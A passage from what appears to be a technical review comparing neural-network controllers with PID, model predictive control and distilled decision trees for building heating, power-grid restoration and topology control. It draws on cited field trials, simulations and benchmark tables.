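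Checking is difficult because some units might be on or off within the range of inputs. The program may have to check both cases for each of these units, so each one doubles the number of combinations. A network with two hidden layers of 64 units has 128 units, which gives about 3 × 10³⁸ combinations in the worst case. Good programs rule out most of them early, but Kohler and colleagues found that the time needed rose steeply even among small policies. There is no single size limit, because a large network can be easier to check over a narrow range of inputs than a smaller one over a wide range.

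A proof about one decision doesn't show that the room stays warm all night. Proving that requires a model of the building and a way to track the range of possible temperatures over time, and any overestimate of that range can grow with each step. Decision trees have the same problem, but each of their decisions is easier to analyse.

A full proof for a controller like Luo's would have to cover several networks and a search over 100,000 combinations, and someone would have to repeat it after each day's retraining. The 59 limits on settings need no proof about the networks, because ordinary code removes every forbidden combination before it reaches them. The 24 limits on temperatures, flows and similar quantities lack this guarantee because they depend on the networks' predictions. Trees are therefore not the only controllers that can be checked, but the firmest guarantees in this deployed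 system come from the readable code around the networks.

### What would change a defender's mind

The performance argument for keeping the network would fail if a readable controller did as well on a plant with dozens of interacting settings. A test could follow Luo's design, alternating between the network, a well-tuned MPC and a small decision tree over a full year. If their energy use differed by less than the measurement error and they broke limits equally rarely, the network would have no performance advantage to justify its opacity. Rudin's reporting rule in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* would require much the same comparison.

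To change their mind, a defender of the neural network who relies on tests and limits would need to see faults that pass thorough automatic tests but that engineers reliably notice when they read a tree or formula. A serious accident caused by such a fault in a working plant would probably persuade more people than any experiment.

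## How much better are neural controllers than PID, rules and predictive control?

In buildings, neural controllers usually beat fixed schedules and simple rules, often using at least 10 per cent less energy. Most of that advantage disappears when they are compared with well-designed model predictive control (MPC). Neural controllers have beaten MPC on some problems where the system is hard to model or the forecasts are poor, but few experiments compare the two directly. *Lessons learned from field demonstrations of model predictive control and reinforcement learning* (Khabbazi, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 104 papers on field tests in heating and cooling, only two of which tested both methods.

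### What makes a comparison fair

A reported saving depends on the baseline, as advocates of simple controllers point out. In *Development of a Soft Actor Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach*, Kathirgamanathan and Mangina (2021) trained a network to choose the cooling setpoint of a simulated office building. In a one-week test, the network cut energy costs by 9.7 per cent compared with the building's default rules. An engineer might have achieved some of that saving by working on the rules for as long as the researchers worked on the network, and a one-week test covers only a small range of weather.

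A fair comparison also gives both controllers the same information. A network that receives forecasts of tomorrow's weather and prices should beat a schedule that receives neither, but that comparison mostly measures the value of the forecasts. *Data-driven Predictive Control for Unlocking Building Energy Flexibility* (2020), a review, found an average saving of 23 per cent over rules in ten papers and attributes much of the advantage to forecasts. Rules can use forecasts too, for example by preheating a room two hours before the price rises.

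Comfort limits are the easiest condition to get wrong, because a controller can always save energy by heating less. When it is −3 °C outside, lowering a room's setpoint from 21 °C to 20 °C cuts heat loss by about 4 per cent without any better control, because the loss is roughly proportional to the indoor–outdoor temperature difference, which falls from 24 degrees to 23. Wang, Willes and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparison of Classical and Deep Reinforcement Learning Methods for HVAC Control*, show how large this effect can be. They used Sinergym, a package that connects learning programs to a building simulator, to compare constant setpoints with two learners in a hot climate. The learners were a DQN and Q-learning, which stores its estimates of return in a table instead of a network.

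| Simulated building | Controller | Energy saved | Time outside 18–27 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | Constant setpoints | – | 0% |
| Data centre | Q-learning | 7% | 26.5% |
| Data centre | DQN | 3% | 7.0% |
| Warehouse | Constant setpoints | – | 4.6% |
| Warehouse | Q-learning | 13% | 36.2% |
| Warehouse | DQN | 10% | 10.9% |

Both learners saved energy, but they broke the limits too often for a data-centre operator to accept either of them. Constant setpoints could also have saved energy if they had broken the limits as often.

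The same training program also produces a different policy from each random seed. The network that managed an office battery in Karlsruhe lost most of its gain when researchers retrained it without one minor input. If a study reports only the best of several training runs, part of its result is luck. Tests should also take place outside the simulator that trained the network, since the network can learn to exploit its errors, as the one on the Siemens benchmark apparently did.

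Few field tests are this careful. Khabbazi and colleagues judged that 71 per cent of the experiments they reviewed may have produced unreliable estimates, based on how each experiment chose its benchmark, how much of the building it controlled and how long it ran. In the remaining 29 per cent, the average saving, weighted towards longer experiments, was 16 per cent in homes and 13 per cent in commercial buildings. Luo and colleagues found similar savings in their chiller-plant trials. However, these averages combine MPC with reinforcement learning, so they measure the gain from advanced control over ordinary control without isolating what a neural network adds.

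### One month each in an occupied house

Ibex-RL, the learned controller whose estimate of solar area turned negative, ran for a month in a 1920s house in Indiana that has a heat pump with electric backup heating. Mulayim and colleagues compared it with an MPC controller that had run there for a month.

Both controllers chose a thermostat setpoint once an hour, planned 24 hours ahead and modelled the house as a simple thermal circuit. Both aimed for 18 °C between midnight and six in the morning and 20 °C for the rest of the day. The main difference was that engineers fitted the MPC model in advance, while Ibex-RL learned its model's parameters from records and adjusted them every night.

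The MPC data come from early 2023 and the Ibex-RL data from early 2025, so the researchers had to correct for the weather. They assumed that daily energy use is a straight line in the average outdoor temperature:

energy = β × (outdoor temperature − 9.8 °C)

The slope β was −5.25 kilowatt-hours per degree with a constant setpoint, −4.29 with MPC and −4.14 with Ibex-RL. On a day that averages 0 °C, these lines give about 51, 42 and 41 kilowatt-hours. All three lines reach zero at 9.8 °C, so the percentage saving is the same at every lower temperature.

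| | Constant setpoint | MPC | Ibex-RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days analysed | 65 | 23 | 23 |
| Saving, corrected for outdoor temperature (95% interval) | – | 18.1% (4.4 to 30.9) | 20.9% (2.6 to 38.3) |
| Saving, corrected for indoor–outdoor difference (95% interval) | – | 11.3% (7.3 to 15.2) | 8.0% (4.1 to 11.9) |
| Average indoor temperature | 19.9 °C | 19.1 °C | 18.3 °C |
| Predicted share of people dissatisfied | 7.3% | 9.9% | 13.5% |
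| Estimated control work for another house | – | 5 days | 2 days |

The first pair of savings doesn't show that the learned controller was better, because the intervals overlap almost completely. Ibex-RL saved an estimated 2.8 percentage points more than MPC, but the interval for that difference runs from 25 points in favour of Ibex-RL to 20 points in favour of MPC.

Ibex-RL also kept the house cooler. To remove that effect, Mulayim and colleagues repeated the calculation using the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. This put MPC ahead by 3.2 points instead, although that difference is also within the margin of error. So more than half of Ibex-RL's apparent saving came from a colder house, and the evidence doesn't favour either controller on efficiency.

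Occupants reported discomfort three times under Ibex-RL. The first was on the second day, when the controller let the house get quite cold before it adapted. The other two times, the house was at the 18 °C the occupants had asked for at that time, so these reports are weaker evidence against the controller. The predicted share of dissatisfied people is stronger evidence, because it exceeded the 10 per cent limit that engineers usually accept. MPC revised its weight on comfort every 12 hours to stay under this limit, while Ibex-RL had a fixed weight in its reward. The difference in comfort may therefore come from the weighting as much as from the control method.

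The trial did not include an ordinary programmable thermostat following the same schedule. It would also have let the house cool at night, with almost no engineering work. It might have lost some of the saving by switching on the inefficient backup heater every morning, which both advanced controllers mostly avoided. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell how much of the 18 or 21 per cent saving required optimisation.

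The clearest advantage of learning was that it needed less engineering, but the figures of two and five days are the researchers' own estimates. Both estimates exclude four days for sensors and connections, and Ibex-RL also reused equipment and knowledge from the MPC project. During its month of operation, failures in outside services or measuring equipment interrupted Ibex-RL five times, and each repair took half a day to two days. The MPC project needed about ten days of maintenance. One day of an engineer's time can cost more than 1,000 dollars in the United States, which is several years of energy savings in a typical home. Neither controller is therefore cheap enough yet to install house by house.

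None of this tests a deep black box, because Ibex-RL is itself a form of MPC that learns its model and cost weights.

### Deep networks in real buildings

Mulayim and colleagues list four earlier trials of reinforcement learning in homes, totalling only 43 days. Three of them used deep networks trained in simulators. One network cut costs in a Tennessee house by 11 to 21 per cent over five days, but the researchers simulated the baseline instead of measuring it. In a Swiss demonstration building, the reported energy savings were 27 per cent in a five-day trial and 26 to 32 per cent in a thirty-day trial, both against measured baselines. These results are promising, but none of the trials included model predictive control.

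The best field comparison of a deep network with predictive control comes from a commercial test building. In *Long-term experimental evaluation and comparison of advanced controls for HVAC systems* (2024), Wang and Dong describe more than five months of tests with three methods:

- A predictive controller that learned its model from data and worked on two levels, rooms and central equipment, saved more than 50 per cent of the baseline's energy.
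- A network trained with the SAC algorithm saved 48 per cent.
- Differentiable predictive control, which trains a policy by calculating gradients through a model of the building, saved 30.6 per cent.

The network nearly matched the predictive controller. It did far better than differentiable predictive control, whose policy also ran quickly but took only minutes to train, while the network took hours. How engineers train a policy can apparently matter more than whether they choose a policy or a planner.

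Savings of around 50 per cent are far above the 13 per cent that Khabbazi and colleagues found in reliable commercial trials, which suggests that the baseline left a lot of room for improvement. The predictive controller took minutes to make a decision, while the network took milliseconds, and it performed worse when its two levels lacked information about each other. Most failures in the trial came from communication errors between the programs and the building, not from the choice of method.

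### Comfort as a limit or a price

Simulation makes fair comparisons easier because every controller can be tested in the same weather, though it doesn't guarantee fairness. *SINERGYM* (2024) describes three kinds of network, each trained for 40 simulated years on a data centre. They saved 15 to 18 per cent during several months of the test year, before the researchers had tuned the training settings. But they were compared with reactive controllers, which respond only after conditions have changed.

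A more careful study appeared in November 2026. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, used a BOPTEST house in Brussels with a heat pump and floor heating. They compared a PI loop, MPC, and networks trained with SAC and with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), another method for continuous actions. MPC and the networks minimised

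energy + w × degrees outside the comfort limits

where the weight w is the price of discomfort. At a very low w, the cheapest plan is not to heat at all. At a very high w, the price works almost like a fixed limit. The researchers tried twelve weights from 0.02 to 2, then much higher ones. They also trained networks that raised their own weight for as long as they kept breaking the limits. In every run, that weight climbed to the maximum of 100.

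The table gives averages over three two-week test periods, with five seeds for each network. One kelvin-hour is an hour spent one degree outside the limits.

| Controller | Weight on comfort | Energy, kWh per m² | Discomfort, kelvin-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI loop | – | 2.50 | 59.1 |
| MPC | 2 | 2.16 | 6.5 |
| SAC | 2 | 2.11 | 13.1 |
| DDPG | 2 | 2.13 | 14.3 |
| MPC | 1,000 | 2.30 | 4.3 |
| SAC | 100 | 3.10 | 3.8 |
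| DDPG | 100 | 2.83 | 5.2 |
| SAC | Self-adjusting | 2.81 | 7.5 |
| DDPG | Self-adjusting | 2.76 | 12.7 |

At a weight of 2, the networks and MPC used 14 to 16 per cent less energy than the PI loop and kept the house much more comfortable. Energy use among the networks and MPC differed by only about 2 per cent. Raising SAC's weight from 2 to 100 increased its energy use by 47 per cent. Liebeskind and colleagues conclude that the weight and the way of handling comfort affect energy use more than the choice of algorithm does. This could explain many conflicting results, because most comparisons report one weight for each method. Two researchers testing the same network and MPC at different weights could reach opposite conclusions about which saves more energy.

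Their conclusion holds less well when comfort limits are strict. MPC with a weight of 1,000 used 2.30 kilowatt-hours per square metre. SAC used 35 per cent more energy than MPC and caused slightly less discomfort, while DDPG used 23 per cent more and caused slightly more discomfort. MPC was clearly the better controller in this house for an operator who treats the limits as firm.

Part of that lead may come from better information, since MPC received exact forecasts of the weather and of the heat from people and appliances for the next 24 hours. The networks received weather forecasts for only five moments, up to 12 hours ahead. They had no forecasts of the heat from people and appliances, and no past measurements from which to infer how warm the floor was. However, each network trained for 1.2 million fifteen-minute steps, the equivalent of 34 years, while the MPC model needed two weeks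 of data. MPC usually offered the better trade-off in the two cold test periods, and SAC did in the mildest one.

The PI loop received the least information. Half of the discomfort under PI control occurred in the two hours after the comfort limits changed, because the loop received no advance signal that occupants were about to return. A timer that raised the setpoint earlier would probably have removed much of this discomfort but used more energy. The researchers searched through 128 combinations of training settings for each network and weight, but they used BOPTEST's PI loop as supplied and changed only its setpoint. The gap between PI and the other methods is therefore an upper estimate of what optimisation adds.

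Earlier simulation studies disagree about whether MPC outperforms neural controllers, as Liebeskind and colleagues point out. Arroyo and colleagues found that MPC outperformed model-free reinforcement learning. Kurte and colleagues found that a DQN achieved 62 per cent of MPC's cost saving when homes shifted their electricity use. Stoffel and colleagues found almost no difference over a simulated year, in which SAC saved 7.1 per cent and several kinds of MPC saved 7.2 to 8.4 per cent. But Ceusters and colleagues found that reinforcement learning outperformed a linear MPC at sites that combine several forms of energy, when the controllers were given realistic, imperfect predictions.

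### Restoring power after a storm

Imperfect forecasts also decide the result when a storm cuts a local grid off from the main network and a controller has to supply hospitals and other critical customers from the remaining generators. In *Curriculum-based Reinforcement Learning for Distribution System Critical Load Restoration*, Zhang, Eseye and colleagues (2022) simulated such a grid with 15 critical loads, a small turbine with limited fuel, a battery, solar panels and a wind generator. Every five minutes for six hours, the controller chose how much of each load to supply and how to use the generators.

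The score rewards each kilowatt supplied, weighted by the customer's priority. One kilowatt at full priority earns 1 point per step, but withdrawing it just after power has returned loses 100 points. An hour of supply earns 12 points and five hours earn 60, so restoring power for five hours or less and then removing it scores worse than leaving the customer waiting.

Zhang and colleagues compared their networks with two MPC controllers. The first relied only on the latest forecast of sun and wind, and the second also held some generating capacity in reserve. With perfect forecasts, the first scored 27.6, close to the best possible result, and the networks reached 91 to 97 per cent of that. MPC was still ahead when the average forecast error at the end of the six hours was 5 per cent, but the networks did better than MPC with larger errors, up to 25 per cent.

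The individual runs show why. When the forecast overestimated the wind, MPC restored customers early and later had to cut them off. The networks had been trained on many bad forecasts and had learned to wait. A network with a six-hour forecast beat one with a one-hour forecast when forecast errors were small, but did worse when they were large.

The comparison somewhat favored the networks. The researchers trained a separate network for each level of forecast error, so each was tuned to the accuracy of its forecasts. The cautious MPC used the same reserve at every level. An MPC that adjusted its reserve to the known error, or planned for many possible wind patterns at once, might have performed as well as the networks.

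The networks had a clearer lead in voltage control. In runs where some voltage left the permitted range, violations lasted more than ten times as long under MPC as under the networks, at every level of forecast error. They were also larger under MPC, though still small, with voltages outside the range averaging about 94.5 per cent of normal, compared with 94.9 per cent under the networks and a lower limit of 95 per cent. MPC planned with a linear approximation of the grid, while the networks had trained on the full simulator that the researchers also used for the test, which would itself be inaccurate for a real grid.

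Zhang and colleagues suggest setting the networks' lower limit at 95.5 per cent to remove the remaining violations. The same half-point margin might also help MPC. It would bring a typical MPC violation up to about the permitted limit, but it might reduce how much power MPC could restore.

In the volt-var experiment by Liu and colleagues, an unrestricted network also beat a planner with a faulty model of the grid.

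Good results also depended on how the networks were trained. When Zhang and colleagues trained networks directly on the full problem, the best of three standard methods scored about 17 to 18, and PPO scored between −27 and 9. Their own networks reached about 23 because they were first trained on an easier version, with perfect forecasts and fewer decisions.

### Where a learned controller leads

Reiter and colleagues find a similar pattern across robotics, vehicles and energy systems. When the plant model is known, most authors report that MPC does better than reinforcement learning. Its costs were less than 4 per cent lower in two comparisons and 16 per cent lower in another. Reinforcement learning has done better where models are poor, but those studies did not use robust MPC, which plans for a range of possible models instead of a single one.

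This pattern follows from how the two methods use a model. MPC has to optimise through its model while the plant is running, so engineers simplify the model until a solver can handle it. A network needs the model only during training, so the simulator can include sudden switches, random events and other details that would slow a solver down or make it fail. When the simplified model is nearly right, MPC loses little by using it, and its optimiser finds better plans than the network. The network can perform better if the training simulator includes something important that the simplified model leaves out.

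The second advantage is speed. In the BOPTEST study, the network took 22 microseconds to choose an action, while MPC took about four seconds. The difference doesn't matter in a house that needs one decision every fifteen minutes. Speed matters more for fast machines, and Reiter and colleagues cite real flights in which a learned policy beat MPC at drone racing. In infrastructure, it would matter most for a large plant with many on-off choices and little time for each decision.

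However, a network isn't always the easier choice for switching. Zhang and colleagues assumed a fixed grid layout. They say that adding switch decisions would be harder for reinforcement learning than for optimisation, because the network would have to take in each new layout and its available actions would change as switches closed. Reiter and colleagues add that networks have particular difficulty learning from rare events with serious consequences, and that a new objective or a changed plant may require retraining. An MPC user can often just edit the objective or the model.

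There is little evidence on how neural controllers compare with PID itself. In the Indiana house, the learned controller chose setpoints and the heat pump's own control system did the regulating, so the trial didn't test a replacement for that system. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues cite one direct comparison, on a chemical reactor with several interacting inputs and outputs and changing conditions. Conventional PID left lasting errors in the concentration, while learning agents removed them. PID's integral term normally removes a steady error, so the loops may have been poorly suited to the reactor or poorly tuned for its changing conditions. They use the result to support letting a neural network tune PID gains, which is a much smaller change than replacing the PID loop.

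There is no good evidence that a deep network controls an ordinary room or house better than a competent MPC, and a better schedule might achieve much of the gain of either. A learned controller is more likely to beat MPC on a plant with many interacting parts, unreliable forecasts or behaviour that a simple model misses, but researchers have seldom tested it there against an MPC designed for the same uncertainty.

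### A trial that would settle the question

For buildings, a decisive trial is affordable. It would compare three controllers: PID loops combined with the best available rules, MPC, and a deep network. A separate team would build each one, with the same number of working days and the same sensors and forecasts, and the organisers would fix the comfort limits in advance. Each team would submit several versions with different weights on comfort, so that the organisers could compare energy use at equal comfort.

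Parts of this design already exist. *Energy performance evaluation of the ASHRAE Guideline 36 control* describes field tests at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee that included conventional control, reinforcement learning and an improved set of published rules. One of these rules adjusts a central setpoint according to how many zones need more heating or cooling. *Experimental evaluation of model predictive control and fuzzy logic control*, by Langner, Kovačević and colleagues, compares heating controllers in three identical buildings. In such buildings, the three controllers could run at the same time in the same weather and swap buildings every week, which would cancel out small differences between the buildings.

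The Indiana results give a rough idea of how long the trial would have to last. With 23 days for each advanced controller, the difference in savings had a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points either way, after correction for indoor temperature. The margin shrinks with the square root of the number of days, so reducing it to 2 points would take (5.5 / 2)² × 23, or about 175 days for each controller. Three buildings could provide that many days in one heating season, and testing cooling would require a summer. Identical weather should reduce the margin further, but the estimate assumes that days are independent, and successive days with similar weather are not.

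The network's team should also install several networks trained from different seeds, chosen before the trial begins. The organisers could introduce a few harmless faults, such as a sensor that reads one degree too high or a forecast that arrives late, because a controller that saves 2 per cent in normal weeks could easily lose that saving in a bad one. They should log every hour of engineering. Only 13 of the 104 papers reviewed by Khabbazi and colleagues discuss the costs or difficulties of installing and maintaining a controller, and in a single house those costs can outweigh any difference in energy.

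Grid researchers can't repeatedly black out a town to compare restoration controllers, but they could test each one on a detailed simulator that neither the MPC team nor the neural network team had used. The organisers would keep the line data and forecast errors secret. The MPC team would be free to plan for uncertainty and adjust its reserves, and the neural controller would no longer be tested on the simulator it was trained on.

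## How much performance is lost when a tree replaces the network?

Measured losses range from none to nearly all of the network's gain. A seven-node tree ran a simulated home battery at about 5 per cent higher cost than its teacher, the network it was trained to copy, while a tree for an office battery kept only about 5 per cent of its teacher's gain. On a simulated power grid, a tree did better than its teacher. Much of this variation comes from the quality of the teacher, the size of the tree and the copying method, so a single figure for the loss would mean little.

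### A grid tree that outlasted its teacher

In *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, Dmitruka and Freivalds used a standard test grid with 14 substations, 20 lines, 6 generators and 11 loads. Inside each substation, lines, generators and loads connect to conductors called busbars. Moving a line from one busbar to another changes the routes power can take, so an operator can relieve an overloaded line without disconnecting customers. The controller could choose among 219 such actions every five minutes.

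The teacher was a network with two hidden layers of 256 units, trained with PPO for 200,000 steps. The researchers built the tree's training set from states in which at least one line was above 85 per cent of its limit. They sampled three actions for each state from the teacher's probabilities, so the same state could appear with contradictory labels. They did not use DAgger's relabelling or VIPER's weights.

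The resulting tree had 100 leaves, and its longest path had 18 tests. It chose the teacher's most probable action in 78.3 per cent of test states. The researchers then ran each controller through 100 episodes that they had kept out of training, each lasting up to three weeks.

| Controller | Completed one week | Completed two weeks | Completed three weeks | Average steps survived, out of 6,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
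| No action | 26 | 8 | 3 | 1,584 |
| Teacher network | 72 | 53 | 37 | 3,884 |
| Decision tree | 85 | 72 | 59 | 4,728 |

With 100 episodes, the lead of 22 has a margin of error of about ±14, so it is unlikely to be due to a lucky choice of episodes. But the comparison used only one teacher, which performed poorly.

### How good was the teacher?

The teacher's entropy, which measures how widely a policy spreads its choices, fell from 5.35 to 1.40 during training. A policy that chose evenly among about four actions would have an entropy of 1.40. Dmitruka and Freivalds acknowledge that the teacher was only partly trained. The teacher also picked its actions at random according to its probabilities while running the grid, whereas the tree always took the same action in the same state.

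A fairer comparison would have the teacher always take its most probable action, but the paper reports no such run. Garrido-Merchán (2026) points out in *From Black Box to Executable Logic* that a network's most probable action may not be its most valuable one, so removing the randomness can raise or lower the return.

Other researchers have trained much better controllers on the same grid. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (Van der Sar, Zocca and Bhulai, 2025) compares PPO networks with a rule that uses no learning. When a line passes 95 per cent of its limit, the rule simulates every permitted action one step ahead and chooses the one that gives the lowest load on the most heavily loaded line. *A Comparative Study of Graph Representations for GNN-Based Power Grid Control* (Degenkolb, Huang and Schäfer, 2026) tests networks that take the grid's layout as input.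 *Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) adds a search over sequences of future actions.

| Work | Controller | Episodes completed | Time steps survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Sar and colleagues | PPO network | 79% | 87% |
| Van der Sar and colleagues | PPO network that sees only line loads | 93% | 96% |
| Van der Sar and colleagues | One-step simulation rule | 100% | 100% |
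| Degenkolb and colleagues | Ordinary PPO network | 93% | 96% |
| Degenkolb and colleagues | Best network using the grid's layout | 97% | 99% |
| Zetto and colleagues | PPO network, basic version | – | 40% |
| Zetto and colleagues | PPO network, tuned, with helper rules | – | 92% |
| Zetto and colleagues | Network combined with search | – | 98% |

On the same measures, Dmitruka and Freivalds's teacher network completed 37 per cent of episodes and survived 64 per cent of steps, while their tree completed 59 per cent and survived 78 per cent. The comparison isn't exact, because their episodes were shorter (three weeks instead of about four), the permitted actions differed, and the better networks had helper rules, such as reconnecting a line as soon as possible. Even so, the tree beat a weak network and did worse than most of the good ones. This experiment doesn't show how much performance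 a tree would lose if it were copied from a network that completes 93 per cent of episodes.

The simulation rule complicates the case for both the tree and the network, because it completed every episode, needs no training and can be stated in one sentence. In another test on a 14-bus grid, *Centrally Coordinated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Topology Control* (2025) reports that a greedy controller survived 96 per cent of the time. But Van der Sar and colleagues' rule took about 370 milliseconds per decision, compared with 2 for the network, and the number of actions to simulate grows quickly with the size of the grid. The task is also easier than real operation. When they added an opponent that cut lines, neither the rule nor any network completed an episode.

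### Mostly one action

The teacher used 149 of its 219 actions in the recorded states, but two dominated: action 147, which rearranges substation 8, and action 67, which rearranges substation 3. The largest leaf that Dmitruka and Freivalds show covers 89.6 per cent of the samples and always outputs action 147.

The rest of the tree can therefore account for at most 10.4 points of the 78.3 per cent fidelity. If the test states fall into the leaves in the same proportions, a policy that always chose action 147 would match the teacher in at least 68 per cent of them. Running that policy on the 100 episodes would have shown how much the other 99 leaves contribute.

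The same paper has further evidence that fidelity mattered little here. The researchers also trained a random forest, which combines the votes of 100 trees and had 190,628 nodes in all. It matched the teacher in only 63.3 per cent of states, 15 percentage points less than the single tree. Yet it completed 59 of the 100 episodes, the same number as the single tree, and their total survival times differed by two steps out of about 472,800.

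The small number of useful actions seems to come from the grid and not just from one teacher. Degenkolb and colleagues found that their networks acted mostly at substations 3, 4 and 8, whichever description of the grid they received. The network that received only line loads completed 93 per cent of episodes with about 12 different actions. But a small set works only if it contains the right actions. When Van der Sar and colleagues restricted a network to nine actions that other researchers had selected, it completed only 27 per cent of episodes.

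### Reading the tree does not explain the network

To find out which measurements each controller relied on, Dmitruka and Freivalds shuffled the values of one variable at a time and recorded how much the decisions changed. The teacher relied most on how heavily line 11 was loaded, while the tree relied most on the busbar to which element 8 was connected. By the tree's built-in measure of importance, 14 of its top 20 variables described connections and only two described line loads.

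The researchers note that this method can mislead when variables are correlated, as they usually are on a grid. But the difference is large and visible in the tree's upper tests. An engineer who reads the tree learns how the tree would run the grid, but little about why the network acted as it did. That is harmless if the tree has replaced the network, but it would be a serious mistake to keep the network in control and give operators the tree as its explanation, the practice Rudin objects to.

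The researchers think operators may find the tree easier to audit, because they already think about switching in terms of which element is on which busbar. They also warn that the rules may work poorly when the same connections occur under different electrical conditions. A tree that mostly checks how the substations are arranged could select the same action even after the load has changed.

### Ten tasks with stronger teachers

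Ringer and Tokic tested distillation more broadly in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, copying networks into trees with up to 1,024 leaves on ten standard tasks. The tasks involve simulated poles, cars, landers and robots, not infrastructure, but they are useful here because they vary in how many things the controller has to set at once.

| Task | What the controller sets | Network | Tree |
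|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | One of 2 actions | 500 | 488 |
| Two-link swing | One of 3 actions | −84 | −86 |
| Car on a hill | One of 3 actions | −101 | −102 |
| Lunar landing | One of 4 actions | 149 | 233 |
| Car on a hill, continuous | 1 number | 94 | 94 |
| Pendulum | 1 number | −174 | −207 |
| Lunar landing, continuous | 2 numbers | 262 | 236 |
| Swimmer | 2 numbers | 355 | 355 |
| Half-cheetah | 6 numbers | 8,898 | 5,023 |
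| Walker | 6 numbers | 3,917 | 1,815 |

The trees lost little or nothing on most of the first eight tasks. The tree scored 44 per cent lower than the network on the half-cheetah and 54 per cent lower on the walker. Its walker scores were also much less consistent, with a standard deviation of 1,061, more than half of its average score, compared with 401 for the network, about a tenth of its average.

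Ringer and Tokic suspect that the limit of 1,024 leaves explains the two large losses. If each leaf stores one fixed action, the tree can output at most 1,024 combinations of the six motor commands. That allows about three levels per motor, which takes 729 combinations, but not four, which takes 4,096. The network can vary all six commands smoothly.

The lunar-landing result resembles the grid result. The tree outscored its teacher, but the teacher averaged only 149 points, and the task counts as solved at 200. Ringer and Tokic suggest that the teacher had overfitted and that the simpler tree generalised better. Whatever the cause, beating a mediocre teacher is weak evidence that trees suit the task better than networks.

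Ringer and Tokic then made the trees smaller. Their best method works like this:

1. Run the tree and count how often it visits each node.
2. Remove a batch of the least visited nodes.
3. Run the smaller tree, and keep the change if the average reward stays above a minimum.
4. If it doesn't, split the batch in half and try each half separately.

For continuous lunar landing, they publish selected steps of the process.

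| Leaves | Average reward | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 236.5 | 95.5 |
| 654 | 219.0 | 125.5 |
| 126 | 163.5 | 149.8 |
| 116 | 137.9 | 164.4 |
| 32 | 206.4 | 91.0 |
| 29 | 185.3 | 130.5 |

The general decline in reward from 1,024 leaves to about 120 is more credible than the score of any particular tree. The 32-leaf tree keeps 78 per cent of the teacher's reward, but the 31-leaf tree scored 168.2 and the 33-leaf tree 194.1, so removing a single leaf appears to change the reward by up to 38 points in either direction. With spreads this large, some of that change is probably noise, and a tree picked for its high score will usually score lower when tested again.

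### Too small a tree, or a bad copy?

When a tree trained to copy a network performs worse than the network, there may be no good tree of that size, or copying may have failed to find one. To tell which, researchers have to search for good trees without copying the network.

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) train a tree with PPO from the start. Their method, SYMPOL, uses ordinary yes-or-no tests when the tree makes a decision, but treats each test as if it were smooth when calculating updates, so gradient descent can change the thresholds. A neural network estimates returns during training, but the tree alone makes the decisions. Because a change near the top of the tree can alter which cases reach the branches below, SYMPOL collects more experience between updates as training goes on.

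The researchers compared SYMPOL with trees trained to copy a network using a form of DAgger, and with soft trees that they hardened after training. Higher scores are better.

| Task | Network | SYMPOL tree | Copied tree, 5 levels | Copied tree, 8 levels | Soft tree | Soft tree after hardening |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 500 | 500 | 446 | 476 | 500 | 128 |
| Pendulum | −191 | −323 | −1,251 | −854 | −310 | −1,343 |
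| Lunar landing | 241 | −57 | −197 | −150 | −124 | −221 |
| Grid world with lava | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.38 |

On the pendulum, the eight-level copy scored 663 points below the network, and the SYMPOL tree, which was trained directly, scored 132 below. SYMPOL trees averaged about 50 nodes and the eight-level copies about 290, so most of the copy's loss came from copying rather than from having too few nodes. On lunar landing, direct training recovered less than a quarter of the copy's shortfall. Either no tree that small can land well, or SYMPOL didn't find one that can.

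The results of Ringer and Tokic point towards the second explanation, since their 32-leaf tree averaged 206 on the continuous version. However, they used an earlier distillation method. According to Marton and colleagues, that method allows a single test to combine several variables, which makes a tree of the same size more powerful but harder to read. Their large copied tree also came within 33 points of its teacher on the pendulum. Copying seems to lose little performance when the tree can have hundreds of leaves, but a great deal when the tree must be small enough to read.

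The last column is relevant to home energy because researchers there often train soft trees and then harden them. Hardening cut the pole-balancing tree's score by three-quarters. Building the tree one test at a time, as the Ghent group did for a heat pump, may avoid some of this loss, but no one has tested both approaches on the same task.

### Provably best small trees

*Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* separates the two kinds of loss more cleanly. Vos and Verwer gave a solver the complete rules of 13 small problems, including every state and the probability of every outcome. The solver searched for the highest-return tree with three levels of tests (at most seven tests and eight leaves). It stopped once it proved that no better tree existed or after two hours.

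For comparison, they used VIPER to copy a perfect teacher into trees of the same size, so none of the difference comes from a weak or noisy teacher. In the table, 0 is the score of random actions and 1 is the best possible score for a policy of any size.

| Problem | Copied with VIPER | Found by the solver | Lost to the size limit | Lost to copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordering stock | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 |
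| Switching traffic lights | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Frozen lake, 4 × 4 | 0.67 | 0.96 | 0.04 | 0.29 |
| Frozen lake, 12 × 12 | 0.19 | 0.68 | At most 0.32 | At least 0.49 |
| XOR | 0.34 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.66 |

(The solver ran out of time on the larger lake, so a better tree may exist.)

On the frozen lake, a walker has to cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. The perfect teacher often goes through the right-hand side of the 12 × 12 lake. A tree with seven tests can't express that whole route, and a walker following the copied tree rarely gets that far. The copied tree still uses some of its few leaves on the right-hand side because the teacher's data include it, and its walker then falls into holes on the left. The solver's tree uses its leaves on the parts of the lake where its walker goes. Among Hein's formulas for the Siemens benchmark, the evolved ones likewise succeeded where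 the copied ones failed.

CART fails on XOR for a different reason, which is that the right action depends on two variables together. Neither variable helps on its own, so CART's greedy search scores both poorly as first splits.

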